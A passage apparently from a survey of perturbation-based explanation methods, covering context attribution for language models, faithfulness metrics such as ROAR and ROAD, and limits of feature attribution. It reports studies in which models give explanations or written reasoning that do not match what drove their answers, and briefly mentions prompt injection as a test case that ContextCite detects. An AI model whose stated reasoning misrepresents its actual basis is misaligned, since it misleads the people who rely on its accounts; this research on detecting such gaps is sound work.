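Deleting "not" would probably change the answer to "Yes", but it replaces a piece of evidence with a false one. Deleting the whole sentence only removes evidence, and the model might then answer "I don't know". Deleting "not" is a good test of whether the model handles negation, while deleting the sentence is a good test of whether the model relies on it.

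Masking "not" leaves open whether the ferry runs, but a mask token is useful only if the model has learned what it means, as experiments by Hase and colleagues showed. Even then, the model may predict the missing word from context. If the next sentence says that the islanders are cut off every Sunday, the model can easily recover "not", and masking it will seem to have no effect. Conditional replacement has the same weakness.

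The last edit changes most of the words but keeps the fact. If the answer changed, the model would be responding to the wording.

### What counts as the same output?

The usual measure of an edit's effect is the likelihood of the original response, the product of the probabilities the model gives to each of its tokens (words or pieces of words). This is easy to compute and detects small effects, but it can fall sharply while the response stays the same. Suppose a response has 20 tokens, each with probability 0.9, and an edit lowers each probability to 0.8. The likelihood falls from 0.12 to 0.012, yet a model that always picks the most probable token would still write the same text.

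Likelihood also depends on wording. An edit may shift probability from "No, it doesn't run on Sundays" to "No, there is no Sunday service", so the original response becomes less likely although the answer is the same. Comparing only the final answers avoids this problem but misses any change too small to alter the answer.

Comparing meanings usually requires a second model as a judge. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (Sarfati, Tiwari et al., 2026) uses one to recognise "the FBI" and "Federal Bureau of Investigation" as the same answer. The judge can make mistakes, so its judgements also need checking.

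### Attributing an answer to its context

People often give a language model documents to answer from and want to know which passages it used. In *ContextCite*, Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024) look for passages that cause a statement, which they distinguish from passages that support it. If a model misreads a sentence and makes a false claim, that sentence caused the claim but doesn't support it.

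ContextCite works much like LIME, with sentences as the features. Each run randomly keeps each sentence of the context with probability 1/2 and deletes the rest. After, say, 32 runs, ContextCite fits the linear model to ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability of the original response, because this quantity has no upper or lower limit. A penalty called LASSO sets most of the coefficients to zero.

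In one example the context had 98 sentences, too many for 32 runs to determine the effect of each one separately. The method therefore assumes that only a few sentences matter, which Cohen-Wang and colleagues found to be common in summaries and answers to questions.

Random deletion also handles repetition better than removing one sentence at a time. Suppose two sentences both say that there is no Sunday ferry. The answer "No" has probability 0.9 if at least one is present and 0.1 otherwise. Removing either alone doesn't change the probability, so both leave-one-out scores are 0. A plain linear fit to all four combinations gives each sentence 0.4. This shows that the pair matters, but it wrongly predicts that deleting one would lower the probability by 0.4. *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes the same failure of leave-one-out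 scores when two agents in a team can do the same work.

With 32 runs, ContextCite matched or beat leave-one-out, attention weights, gradients and text similarity on three datasets. The tests measured how much deleting the top-scoring sentences lowered the response's log-probability, and how well the scores predicted the effects of random deletions. Since ContextCite is fitted to random deletions, success on the second test doesn't show that deletion is the right perturbation. The result on prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a document, is stronger because the experimenters knew what had caused the response. ContextCite ranked the planted text first more than 95% of the time.

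ContextCite can also explain a single statement by holding the earlier part of the response fixed, but this can hide a source's influence. If the response has already said that no ferry runs on Sunday, the next sentence, "Take the Saturday boat", remains likely even after the source is deleted.

### Making context attribution cheaper

ContextCite needs new model runs for every response it explains. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, 2025) presents AT2, a method that learns from deletions only once. AT2 fits a coefficient for each attention head so that the weighted sum of the heads' attention to a passage predicts the effect of deleting that passage. It reuses these coefficients for new responses, so explaining one requires only its attention weights.

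AT2 performed about as well as methods that run many deletions for each example. A plain average of attention weights was much less reliable, probably because some heads attend to passages that have little effect on the response. Cohen-Wang and colleagues also used AT2 to trace final answers back to sentences in a model's intermediate reasoning.

*Real-Time Visual Attribution Streaming in Thinking Model* (2026) applies the idea to regions of an image, using 1,152 attention features for a model with 32 layers and 36 heads per layer. Its method learns only from examples that the model answered correctly, so it may work less well on wrong answers, which often most need explaining.

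*Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (Liaw, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) estimates all the leave-one-out scores together. It gives each token a weight w that runs from 0 (fully present) to 1 (removed). The gradient at w = 0 can miss the effect of removal. For example, if the output is 1 − w², the gradient is 0, but removing the token lowers the output from 1 to 0. The algorithm therefore computes the gradient exactly, estimates the higher-order terms from random combinations of tokens, and removes the few tokens with the most uncertain estimates one at a time.

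The number of model evaluations needed for an error of about ε grows as

√(ln(1/ε)) / ε

and doesn't depend on the length of the prompt. At ε = 0.01 this is about 215, times a constant, whereas direct removal from a prompt of 100,000 tokens takes 100,000 runs. Liaw and colleagues also prove that no algorithm with the same kind of access can improve on this by more than a constant factor.

The guarantee requires the higher-order terms to shrink quickly. Whether they do depends on what it means to remove part of a token, which has no agreed definition. Liaw and colleagues gradually mask the attention to the token, and their measurements on a one-billion-parameter model were consistent with the requirement. But even perfectly estimated leave-one-out scores would be 0 for both copies of the ferry sentence.

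### When the model already knows the answer

A supporting passage can also score near zero because the model learned the same fact in training. Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026), in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, regard this as a failure. In their example, a passage correctly states that a command works in version 1 of a programming library. Deleting it has little effect because the model had already learned this. A low score therefore doesn't show whether a passage is redundant or irrelevant.

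They compared each method's ranking of passages before and after training the model on related material. For four methods, including ContextCite, agreement between the two rankings on LLaMA 3 8B was only 0.36 to 0.43 on a scale from 0 to 1. They argue that a faithful ranking should stay the same, because a passage that supports the answer still supports it after the model has learned the fact.

This seems wrong for an explanation of what the model does. Training changed the model, and the passage's score should fall if the model no longer needs it. Cohen-Wang and colleagues designed ContextCite to attribute a statement the model can make without the context to no part of the context. But Trinh and colleagues are right that a reader who wants to check the answer still needs the supporting passage. That reader should use a method that identifies supporting passages, and shouldn't discard passages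 because their causal scores are low.

Measuring correct answers instead of likelihood is helpful in either case. The passage that the TokenShapley method ranked first restored, by itself, 46% of the accuracy that the full context added. Removing it from the full context lost only 6%, presumably because other passages contained the same information.

### Rewrites by another model

A second language model can produce fluent edits, such as changing the ferry's day or reversing a patient's test result. But it may change more than the researcher intended, or produce a combination of details that wouldn't occur. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, found that one such method produced medically inconsistent descriptions of breast cancer patients. They also criticise random word insertions because these can be irrelevant to the question.

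Changing one concept at a time is safer but can miss interactions between concepts. A rewrite that goes too far can make the model's answer depend on something its explanation never mentioned. In an example that Mayne and colleagues take from earlier work, a model's explanation is that a hummingbird is heavier than a pea because it weighs 2 grams and the pea weighs 1. The rewritten question asks whether a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill, so predicting the answer requires knowing what weight the model assigns to a dollar bill.

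One alternative that keeps the inputs realistic is to use other real records that differ from the original in at most two features. When two features differ, however, the comparison can't show which one changed the answer. These records are therefore better for testing whether an explanation generalises than for attributing the answer to a single feature.

### Training a model to accept the perturbation

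Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, define faithfulness relative to a chosen family of interventions, such as masking one word. Their definition has two parts:

- **Agreement:** the attribution predicts the effect of each intervention to within a stated tolerance.
- **Validity:** the model's training included such interventions, or explicitly prepared the model for them.

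Agreement and validity are both necessary. An attribution could perfectly predict how a model responds to a token the model never saw in training, which would satisfy agreement but not validity. Masking is valid for a model trained on masked text, but an attribution could still fail to predict how that model responds to it.

Under this definition, an explanation can be faithful for one kind of change and not another. In the ferry example, scores that predict the effect of masking might not predict the effect of a rewrite. The definition doesn't specify which interventions to use, so a researcher could satisfy it with a set too narrow to be useful.

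Steerling-8B learns by filling in masked words. Training hides anywhere from almost none to almost all of the words, so a masked prompt resembles its training inputs. Ordinary language models learn to predict the next word from unmasked text and have no mask token.

Madsen and colleagues score input words using integrated gradients, with the mask token as the reference. The model was trained on whole words and whole mask tokens, not blends of the two, so only the endpoints of the path from the mask token to the real word are clearly valid inputs, although the paper describes the points on the path as states the model was trained on. If the method moves one word at a time along this path, the word's score approaches the effect of masking it, which one extra run of the model would measure directly. If it moves all the words together, as integrated gradients usually does, the scores add up to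 the effect of masking every word and need not predict the effect of masking any single one.

The Steerling-8B experiments mostly concern concepts rather than input words. Before choosing a word, the model splits its hidden representation into about 33,000 labelled concepts, three times as many unlabelled ones, and a remainder. Each word's score is a simple sum of contributions from these parts, so each part's contribution can be calculated exactly. The team also trained smaller models, with computing power varying by a factor of a thousand, and used them to predict the large model's results.

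| Measure | Predicted | Steerling-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Error in filling in masked words (lower is better) | 2.61 | 2.72 |
| Overlap between labelled and unlabelled concepts (lower is better) | 2.157 | 1.550 |
| Share of a word's score that comes from concepts | 0.915 | 0.876 |
| Fit between a concept's label and its top words, from 1 to 5 | 3.87 | 3.77 |

The concept measures improved with more computing power. Steerling-8B came within about 10% of the average benchmark performance of similar-sized open models that used 2 to 16 times as much computing power, which is good evidence that a developer can build in such constraints without losing much ability. But the 0.876 figure includes concepts with no human-readable label, and none of these measures tests whether the input scores predict the effect of masking a word. The experiments therefore support the design more than its word-level explanations.

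### Do a model's own explanations predict its behaviour?

Language models can also explain themselves in words, and perturbations offer a way to test what they write. Mayne and colleagues gave a model a record, such as a patient's details, and asked for an answer and an explanation. A second model then predicted the first model's answer to a similar record, once without the explanation and once with it. Their score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation achieves:

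gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If accuracy rises from 70% to 79%, the gain is 9 points out of a possible 30, or 30%.

They tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of records from seven datasets, with five models making the predictions. Every model's explanations improved the predictions, with gains from 11.0% to 36.5%. A model's own explanations helped more than explanations by other models that had given the same answer, even when the other models were stronger. This suggests that the explanations contain some information specific to the model, beyond general good sense about the task.

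But roughly 5% to 15% of the explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue into four men instead of swerving into four women, and explained that it would take no active measures. When the sexes were swapped, it swerved into the men, contrary to its explanation.

That example looks like hidden bias, but it may not be typical. In a task about predicting income, changes in education and occupation made misleading explanations more likely, while changes in sex, race and age made almost no difference. The test also can't show that a helpful explanation describes how the model reached its answer, because a rule made up afterwards would score well if it happened to match the model's later choices.

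### Training models to report what a deletion would do

Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, trained models to predict the result of a deletion. They added a hint such as "Hint: A" to multiple-choice questions and asked the models whether removing it would change the answer, and if so, what the new answer would be. They chose the questions so that removing the hint changed the answer about half the time.

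| Model predicting Qwen3-8B's behaviour | Fully correct predictions |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, trained for the task | 83.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained for the task | 58.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 8.9% |

The untrained model predicted a change only 8.6% of the time, so it almost always failed to report the hint's influence. Training helps, and Li and colleagues argue that a model also has privileged access to its own workings. They found a smaller advantage when models predicted the results of activation patching, where Qwen3-8B was correct 64.0% of the time and Llama 54.1%.

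The hint experiment may have a simpler explanation. Without the hint, Qwen3-8B answers the original question, and a trained copy would tend to give the same answer. The copy could therefore make good predictions by ignoring the hint and answering the question, without having learned how the hint affected the original model. Llama would do worse because it gets different questions right and wrong. One could test this by comparing Qwen3-8B with another model that gives nearly the same answers.

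### When the forecast changes but the reasoning doesn't

Sarfati and colleagues studied a model that reads news articles, writes out its reasoning and forecasts an event. They removed one article at a time from 354 questions, giving 1,303 comparisons, and averaged three forecasts for each version. They then measured how much the written reasoning changed beyond its usual variation between samples.

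Changes in the forecast correlated only weakly with changes in the reasoning (rank correlation 0.215). The forecast moved by more than 5 percentage points in 460 comparisons, and in 107 of these the reasoning did not change beyond its usual variation.

Sarfati and colleagues also used a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations and estimates whether its forecast is correct. Changes in the probe's estimate had a rank correlation of 0.565 with changes in the forecast. This correlation isn't directly comparable with the earlier one, because it also includes 489 tests in which the team inserted a fake article. In the 107 cases where the reasoning didn't change, the probe's estimate still moved in the same direction as the forecast 78.5% of the time.

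Some of those 107 cases may be due to chance. If single forecasts had a standard deviation of 10 points, the averages of two sets of three forecasts would differ by more than 5 points over half the time, even with no article removed. The probe reads activations from the written reasoning, so its output could reflect the same random variation. The measure of how much the reasoning changed is also crude. It compares words and characters, so adding a single "not" would barely affect it.

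When fake articles were inserted, by contrast, the model changed its forecast and cited the fake article on 81.2% of questions. It changed its forecast without mentioning the article on only 2.5%. An inserted article that contradicts the others probably prompts the model to comment on it, while a missing article gives it nothing to mention.

In another experiment, the team made a larger model answer immediately. On 67% of test questions, it gave the same answer as it usually did after reasoning, with nearly the same confidence. For many questions, then, the articles may have had most of their effect before the model wrote any reasoning, which could explain how an article can affect the forecast without being mentioned in the reasoning.

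## How can one test whether an explanation is faithful?

One way to test a written explanation of a forecast is to remove a news article and check whether the forecast changes. Researchers test attributions and sufficient sets in much the same way, by perturbing the features that an explanation picks out and checking whether the score responds as the explanation implies. The tests differ in what they remove and in which response counts as a success, and these differences can determine which explanation is judged most faithful.

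### The standard metrics

Let s(x) be the score of the predicted class and R the set of features that an explanation selects. Two common metrics, which Jay DeYoung and colleagues introduced for text, compare the original score with the score after a single perturbation:

comprehensiveness = s(x) − s(x without R)

sufficiency = s(x) − s(x with only R)

High comprehensiveness means that the prediction depends on R. Low sufficiency means that R is enough to support the prediction, so a lower sufficiency score is better, despite the name.

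Deletion and insertion test a complete ranking of the d features. With T_i for the i top-ranked ones,

deletion = Σ_i s(x without T_i)

insertion = Σ_i s(x with only T_i)

where i runs from 1 to d. Low deletion and high insertion are good. Many papers divide by d, which turns the sums into averages.

Infidelity, from Chih-Kuan Yeh and colleagues, tests the size of each attribution. It subtracts a random change I from the input and compares the change in score that the attributions φ predict with the actual one:

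infidelity = E[ (φ·I − (s(x) − s(x − I)))² ]

These metrics can disagree even on a very small model. Suppose a model with three features gives these scores:

| Features kept | Score |
|---|---|
| all three | 1.0 |
| 1 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 0.3 |
| 3 | 0 |
| 2 and 3 | 0.9 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.6 |

Suppose an explanation may name only one feature. Feature 1 is the better choice on sufficiency, where lower is better, because naming it gives 0.4 and naming feature 2 gives 0.7. Feature 2 is the better choice on comprehensiveness, because removing it lowers the score by 0.4, while removing feature 1 lowers it by only 0.1.

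Rankings have the same problem. The ranking 1, 2, 3 does better than the ranking 2, 1, 3 by 0.3 on insertion and worse by 0.3 on deletion. Symmetric relevance gain, which subtracts the deletion score from the insertion score, gives the two rankings the same score.

Infidelity can support ranking either feature 1 or feature 2 higher, depending on how many features are removed at a time. Suppose every feature equals 1 and removing it means setting it to 0. If the random changes remove one feature at a time, a perfect explanation gives feature 1 a score of 0.1 and feature 2 a score of 0.4. If they remove two at a time, the only perfect explanation gives the three features scores of 0.65, 0.35 and 0.05, so feature 1 ranks first.

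Shanklin and colleagues prove that faithfulness metrics can disagree, using a four-feature model for which infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness each rank a different explanation first. Adding a feature never lowers this model's score, so the disagreement doesn't depend on the model behaving strangely.

### Tests that share the faults of the methods

Most of these tests perturb inputs just as the explanation methods do. If black patches make a network predict "crossword puzzle", they can distort both an explanation that relies on them and the test meant to catch the error. A method can also score better because it uses the same replacement as the test.

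Picard, Boissin and colleagues show in *Back to the Baseline* (2024) that this can happen even with a linear model. When the test replaces removed features with zeros, ranking features by weight times value gives the best possible deletion score. Occlusion, RISE and integrated gradients all rank a linear model's features this way. When the test instead adds random noise between 0 and 1, Picard and colleagues conclude that the best ranking is by weight alone, which is the ranking plain gradients give.

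The second result appears to have a sign error, but the metric does depend on the replacement, even for a simple linear model. The model 3·x1 + x2 has a score of 4 at the input (1, 1). Zeroing x1 lowers the score to 1 and zeroing x2 lowers it to 3, so perturbing x1 first gives the lower deletion score. Adding noise with a mean of 0.5 raises the expected score to 5.5 if it is added to x1 and to 4.5 if it is added to x2. The lower deletion score then comes from perturbing x2 first, which reverses the gradient's ranking.

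Picard and colleagues tested more than 15 attribution methods on ResNet50. The methods' rankings by deletion score depended heavily on what replaced the removed pixels, while their rankings by insertion score stayed fairly stable across 11 replacements. However, about 80% of the insertion score came from images far from the training data, judging by the network's activations, whereas most of the deletion score came from images closer to it.

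They think these two findings are connected because insertion starts from a completely replaced image, so it gives the best score to whichever method makes the image look normal again soonest, whatever the replacement was. That seems plausible, and it means that stable rankings don't show that a test is good. Symmetric relevance gain, which its inventors had proposed as a more stable metric, also gave different rankings when Picard and colleagues tried ten replacements.

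None of the existing replacements removed information well without producing unfamiliar images. They proposed optimising an image for each network so that the activations entering its last layer are all zero, and using that image as the replacement. This achieved a better balance, but partly by construction, because they measured information removal by how far the class scores shrank. A better balance also doesn't show that the resulting rankings of methods are correct.

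A test can also be unfair because it measures something different from what the explanation describes. In *The Directed Prediction Change*, Iselborn, Dembinsky and colleagues (2025) found that gradients did barely better than random scores on a deletion-style metric, even for linear models, where the gradient gives the exact effect of small changes. For example, in 3·x1 + x2 at (0.1, 1), a small increase in x1 has three times the effect of the same increase in x2. But zeroing x1 lowers the output by only 0.3, while zeroing x2 lowers it by 1.

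Their alternative reverses the sign of a score change when the attribution and the perturbation point in opposite directions. It needed 40 model runs per explanation, while a reliable estimate of infidelity needed 640. They recommend using it alongside the old metric, which is still suitable for methods that compare an input with a reference.

### Retraining after removal

In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) tried to deal with unfamiliar inputs by retraining. Their test, ROAR (remove and retrain), ranks the pixels of every training and test image by estimated importance, replaces the top-ranked ones with the average colour, and trains new networks from scratch on the altered training images. If the ranking is good, the new networks' accuracy should fall quickly as more pixels are replaced.

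ResNet-50 was 76.68% accurate on unmodified ImageNet images. Replacing a random 90% of the pixels reduced the original network's accuracy to 0.5%, but retrained networks reached 63.53%. Missing information evidently did not cause most of the original drop.

Under this test, gradients, integrated gradients and a related method called guided backpropagation did no better than random rankings or an edge-detecting filter. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, which combine gradients from 15 noisy copies of the image, did far better.

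The main objection to ROAR is that it tests explanations on a retrained model instead of the original. In the example of the two matching coins, the original model outputs x1 and ignores its copy, x2. If a researcher removes x1 from all the data and retrains, the new model can use x2 and stay perfectly accurate. A correct explanation that names x1 therefore scores no better than a wrong one that names x2. Hooker and colleagues suggest watching for a sudden drop in accuracy once all the copies are gone. That would reveal the redundancy, but not which copy the original model used.

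*GANMEX* (2020) makes the same objection, that ROAR is more a measure of how well a method finds a dataset's key features. This may also explain why gradients and integrated gradients beat random rankings in other tests, including Brocki and Chung's blurring experiment.

ROAR also seems to reward blurry maps. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, improved ROAR scores by processing attribution maps without using the model or the data. Such processing can't add information about the model, so a better ROAR score is not evidence of a more informative map. The higher scores may still be deserved, because the processing could improve the ranking of pixels by averaging out noise. Hooker and colleagues noticed that their two best methods tended to remove whole objects while the others removed scattered pixels, so some of those two methods' success may also come from the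 shape of their masks.

### Hiding the mask

Retraining also makes the test vulnerable to label leakage. If the task is to classify an object as being on the left or the right, removing the pixels that a good explanation highlights leaves a hole on the same side as the object. The retrained network can use the hole to predict the label, so its accuracy stays high and the good explanation gets a bad score.

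*A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* measured how much the pattern of removed pixels reveals about an image's class. A network trained only on the masks, which show where pixels were removed but contain no pixel values, reached almost 80% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 85% with full images. The paper's alternative test, ROAD (remove and debias), fills in the removed pixels by interpolating from their neighbours, adds a little noise and doesn't retrain the network.

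The table shows how well different versions of the test agreed in ranking eight attribution methods, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none.

| Versions compared | Fixed colour | Interpolation |
|---|---|---|
| Most important first and least important first, with retraining | −0.01 | 0.61 |
| Most important first and least important first, without retraining | 0.01 | 0.58 |
| With and without retraining, most important first | 0.15 | 0.84 |
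| With and without retraining, least important first | 0.09 | 0.94 |

When the test replaced removed pixels with a fixed colour, one version of SmoothGrad ranked last of four methods if the most important pixels were removed first, but ranked first if the least important were. Replacing them with interpolated values eliminated this contradiction. With interpolation, retraining hardly changed the rankings, so ROAD can skip it, which cut the time to evaluate one method from 3,903 seconds to 33.

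ROAD's results with and without retraining agree, which is useful evidence that unfamiliar inputs no longer dominate them. Agreement between the two removal orders is harder to interpret. Removing the least important features first is essentially insertion in reverse, and insertion and deletion can disagree even when nothing has gone wrong, as they do in the three-feature model. The paper says that perfect agreement might not be desirable, because a method can be better at finding unimportant pixels than important ones.

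Interpolating between neighbours makes sense for pixels but not for the entries in a credit file, and *Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)* (2024) notes that ROAD applies only to images. Song and colleagues found that blurriness is associated with better scores in ROAD too. *Spectral-Spatial Interpretation* (2026) still uses ROAD on satellite images as a check alongside ordinary deletion and insertion, but claims only that it reduces some artefacts, without eliminating every shift in the data.

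### Preparing the model for the test

ROAR retrains the model on inputs masked according to the explanation, and the label leaks through those masks. *F-Fidelity* (2024) instead fine-tunes the model on random masks, which can't reveal the label, and then uses the fine-tuned model to evaluate every explanation.

To test F-Fidelity, the researchers degraded an explanation method's output in steps by adding more and more randomness. A good metric should rank the versions in order of damage, and F-Fidelity did so more reliably than earlier metrics on images, time series and text. The paper also shows that, for a faithful explanation, plotting the metric against mask size can reveal how many features the true explanation contains.

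This is a sensible minimum requirement for any metric. But the known order holds only if the original explanation was good, since adding noise to a useless ranking does not make it worse. A metric could also order damaged versions of one method's explanations correctly and still compare two different methods unfairly.

Brocki and Chung (2023), in *Feature Perturbation Augmentation for Reliable Evaluation of Importance Estimators in Neural Networks*, include perturbed images in training from the start, setting random pixels and small squares to zero. They measure fidelity as the area between two curves, one for removing the least important pixels first and the other for the most important first, so a larger area indicates higher fidelity. The table gives results for ResNet-50 on Food101, a collection of food photographs.

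| Method | Ordinary training | Training with perturbed images |
|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Integrated gradients | 11.6 | 67.7 |
| Gradient × pixel value | 8.7 | 66.0 |
| SmoothGrad × pixel value | 30.3 | 69.4 |
| SmoothGrad-Squared | 31.2 | 31.3 |

After the new training, removing pixels with negative scores raised the class score, as it should if those pixels are evidence against the class. With ordinary training, removing such pixels immediately lowered the class score. This suggests that the negative scores were meaningful and that artefacts had hidden the pixels' effect.

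The three methods that improved so much all multiply by the pixel's value. For a linear model, gradient times value is exactly the effect of setting a pixel to zero, which is the perturbation used in both the training and the test. Some of the improvement may therefore come from the new network responding more simply to zeroed pixels, which would make its responses easier for these methods to predict. The methods would then be faithful to the new network, but we would learn little about the old one.

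Accuracy on Food101 also fell from 83.5% to 81.5%. Because the training masks are random, Brocki and Chung expect the training to protect the network only against random perturbations, not against ones optimised to exploit it.

For language models, the loss in performance can be smaller. *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (2023) fine-tuned RoBERTa to handle masked words and found no loss on any of 16 datasets. As with other mask-trained models, the method helps only if the developer releases the fine-tuned version.

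### Planting the right answer

Another approach is to use synthetic data, where it is known which features matter. Hooker and colleagues generated points with 16 features, only four of which were informative about the label, and fitted a linear model. They then removed features in the order given by the worst possible ranking, which put the 12 uninformative features first. Accuracy fell quickly if they didn't retrain the model, as if the ranking were good. When they did retrain it, accuracy didn't fall until all 12 uninformative features were gone.

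They take this as a success for ROAR, but it also illustrates the main objection to the method. All 16 features shared a large source of noise, and a linear model can use uninformative features to cancel such noise. For example, if one feature is signal plus noise and another is the noise alone, subtracting the second from the first recovers the signal. The fitted model almost certainly used some of the 12 uninformative features to cancel noise, so removing them damaged it. A retrained model could cancel the noise using the four informative features alone. The planted answer therefore correctly identified the informative features in the data, but probably not all the features the fitted model relied on.

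Planted signals in the time-series benchmark have the same weakness. Writing the model by hand avoids it. But occlusion, LIME and Shapley values give different scores even for the toy rule, which is fully known, and each score correctly describes some property of the rule. We can therefore use a known function to choose between explanations only after specifying what each one is meant to measure.

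### Choosing a test by its use

Shanklin and colleagues build their account of faithfulness metrics on this point. They write a metric as

faithfulness(e) = A over ω of ℓ(ω)

where e is the explanation. Each ω is a comparison between the original input and an altered one, ℓ records how favourable the model's response is to the explanation, and A combines the results into one number.

| Metric | Comparisons | Favourable response | How to combine |
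|---|---|---|---|
| Infidelity | Random changes to the input | The attributions predict the change in score | Mean |
| Comprehensiveness | Selected features removed | The score falls | One comparison |
| Sufficiency | Only selected features kept | The score holds | One comparison |
| Deletion | More and more top features removed | The score is low | Mean |
| Insertion | More and more top features restored | The score is high | Mean |
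| Faithfulness correlation | Random sets of a fixed size replaced | Sets with larger total attributions cause larger falls | Correlation |

ROAR does not fit this scheme because it changes the model as well as the input.

They argue that most disagreements between metrics arise because the metrics test different claims, not because of errors in measuring one quantity. The person choosing a metric therefore has to justify the choice by what the explanation is for. The three-feature model supports this, because sufficiency and comprehensiveness would disagree about it however carefully they were measured. Artefacts are a separate problem that remains even when the metric tests the right claim.

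Shanklin and colleagues use as their case study the notice that a US lender must send when it refuses credit, stating the principal reasons. Researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed choosing these reasons by grouping related entries into factors, using Shapley values to divide the gap between the applicant's score and that of an approved reference profile among them, and naming the factors with the largest shares. Shanklin and colleagues prove that, for notices of a fixed length, this gives the same ranking as a version of faithfulness correlation. The procedure therefore implicitly relies on that metric, and one can ask whether the metric suits the purpose.

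They argue for a reference profile close to the approval threshold, because the notice explains why the lender refused the application instead of approving it and should tell applicants where they fell short. One example method in the official interpretation compares the applicant with people at or just above the passing score. The bank's procedure allows such a reference, but its published illustration uses a stronger profile, at the favourable 75th percentile of every entry.

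The case for Shapley values is less clear. They suit the notice if "principal reasons" means the factors with the largest shares of responsibility for the gap. The rules don't require that reading, and a notice doesn't have to say how much each factor contributed. The notice is also supposed to help applicants correct errors. In the earlier example, a short history and high use of credit together add 4 to the default score, delinquency adds 3 and recent inquiries add 2.5. A notice can give two reasons:

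| Reasons named | How they were chosen | Fall in the default score if both are corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Delinquency and inquiries | Largest Shapley values | 5.5 |
| Short history and high use of credit | Largest effects one at a time | 4 |
| Delinquency and high use of credit | Largest effect as a pair | 7 |

Replacing factors one at a time does worst here because it selects both factors behind a single joint effect. Measuring the comprehensiveness of the notice as a whole would select the third pair, which best fits the purpose of correction. But delinquency and short history would also lower the score by 7. If the notice listed those two factors and the error was in the entry for credit use, the applicant would still have no reason to check that entry.

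The notices are also meant to discourage discrimination by making lenders state the grounds for their decisions. For that purpose, a notice should name the factors the model relied on, whether or not the applicant can change them. Shanklin and colleagues leave open how to weigh these purposes, which seems right, since a single ranking may not serve both.

### What no attribution can guarantee

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that attribution methods that are both linear and complete, such as SHAP and integrated gradients, can be no better than random guessing for answering some questions about how a model behaves. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the model's output and a reference output. The result holds when the possible models are varied enough, as neural networks are.

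Suppose two models with one feature, x, both output 0 at the reference x = 0 and 1 at the actual input x = 1. The first model's output rises steadily, while the second's rises to 2 at x = 0.5 and falls from there on. A complete attribution must give the feature a score of 1 in both cases. But increasing x slightly from 1 raises the first model's output and lowers the second's, so a user can't tell from the score which way the output will go. Running each model once more, at x = 1.1, would show the direction.

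Bilodeau and colleagues recommend testing the model directly. Once someone has defined the task, such as finding out whether a model relies on a spurious feature or which change would reverse a decision, running the model repeatedly can work better than many complex attribution methods.

The theorems show only that attributions can fail. A user who knows the model is close to linear, for instance, can still learn a lot from attributions. The theorems also apply only to methods that are both complete and linear, so they don't cover alternatives such as sufficient sets with a verified guarantee.

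*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) considers the result unsurprising, because a linear summary can't capture a highly nonlinear model. It presents its own impossibility result for much simpler functions with a single group of correlated features, and proposes scoring groups of features rather than individual features. That would help with the credit example, where the two interacting factors could share one score of 4.

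*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof of a different limit. When features are strongly correlated, equally good models can rely on different ones, so no complete ranking of the features can be both faithful to each model and stable across all of them. In the coin example, one model may use x1 and another x2, and a single ranking would be wrong about at least one of them. This result doesn't constrain someone explaining one fixed model, because they can give up stability. But a lender that retrains its model every month should expect the stated reasons to change even for identical applicants.

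Direct testing also has limits. It shows only the effects of the changes someone thought to try. It works best when the altered input could really occur, such as the same loan application with a debt paid off and the entries that depend on it updated. Running the model on a photograph with a grey square in it brings back the problem of unfamiliar inputs.
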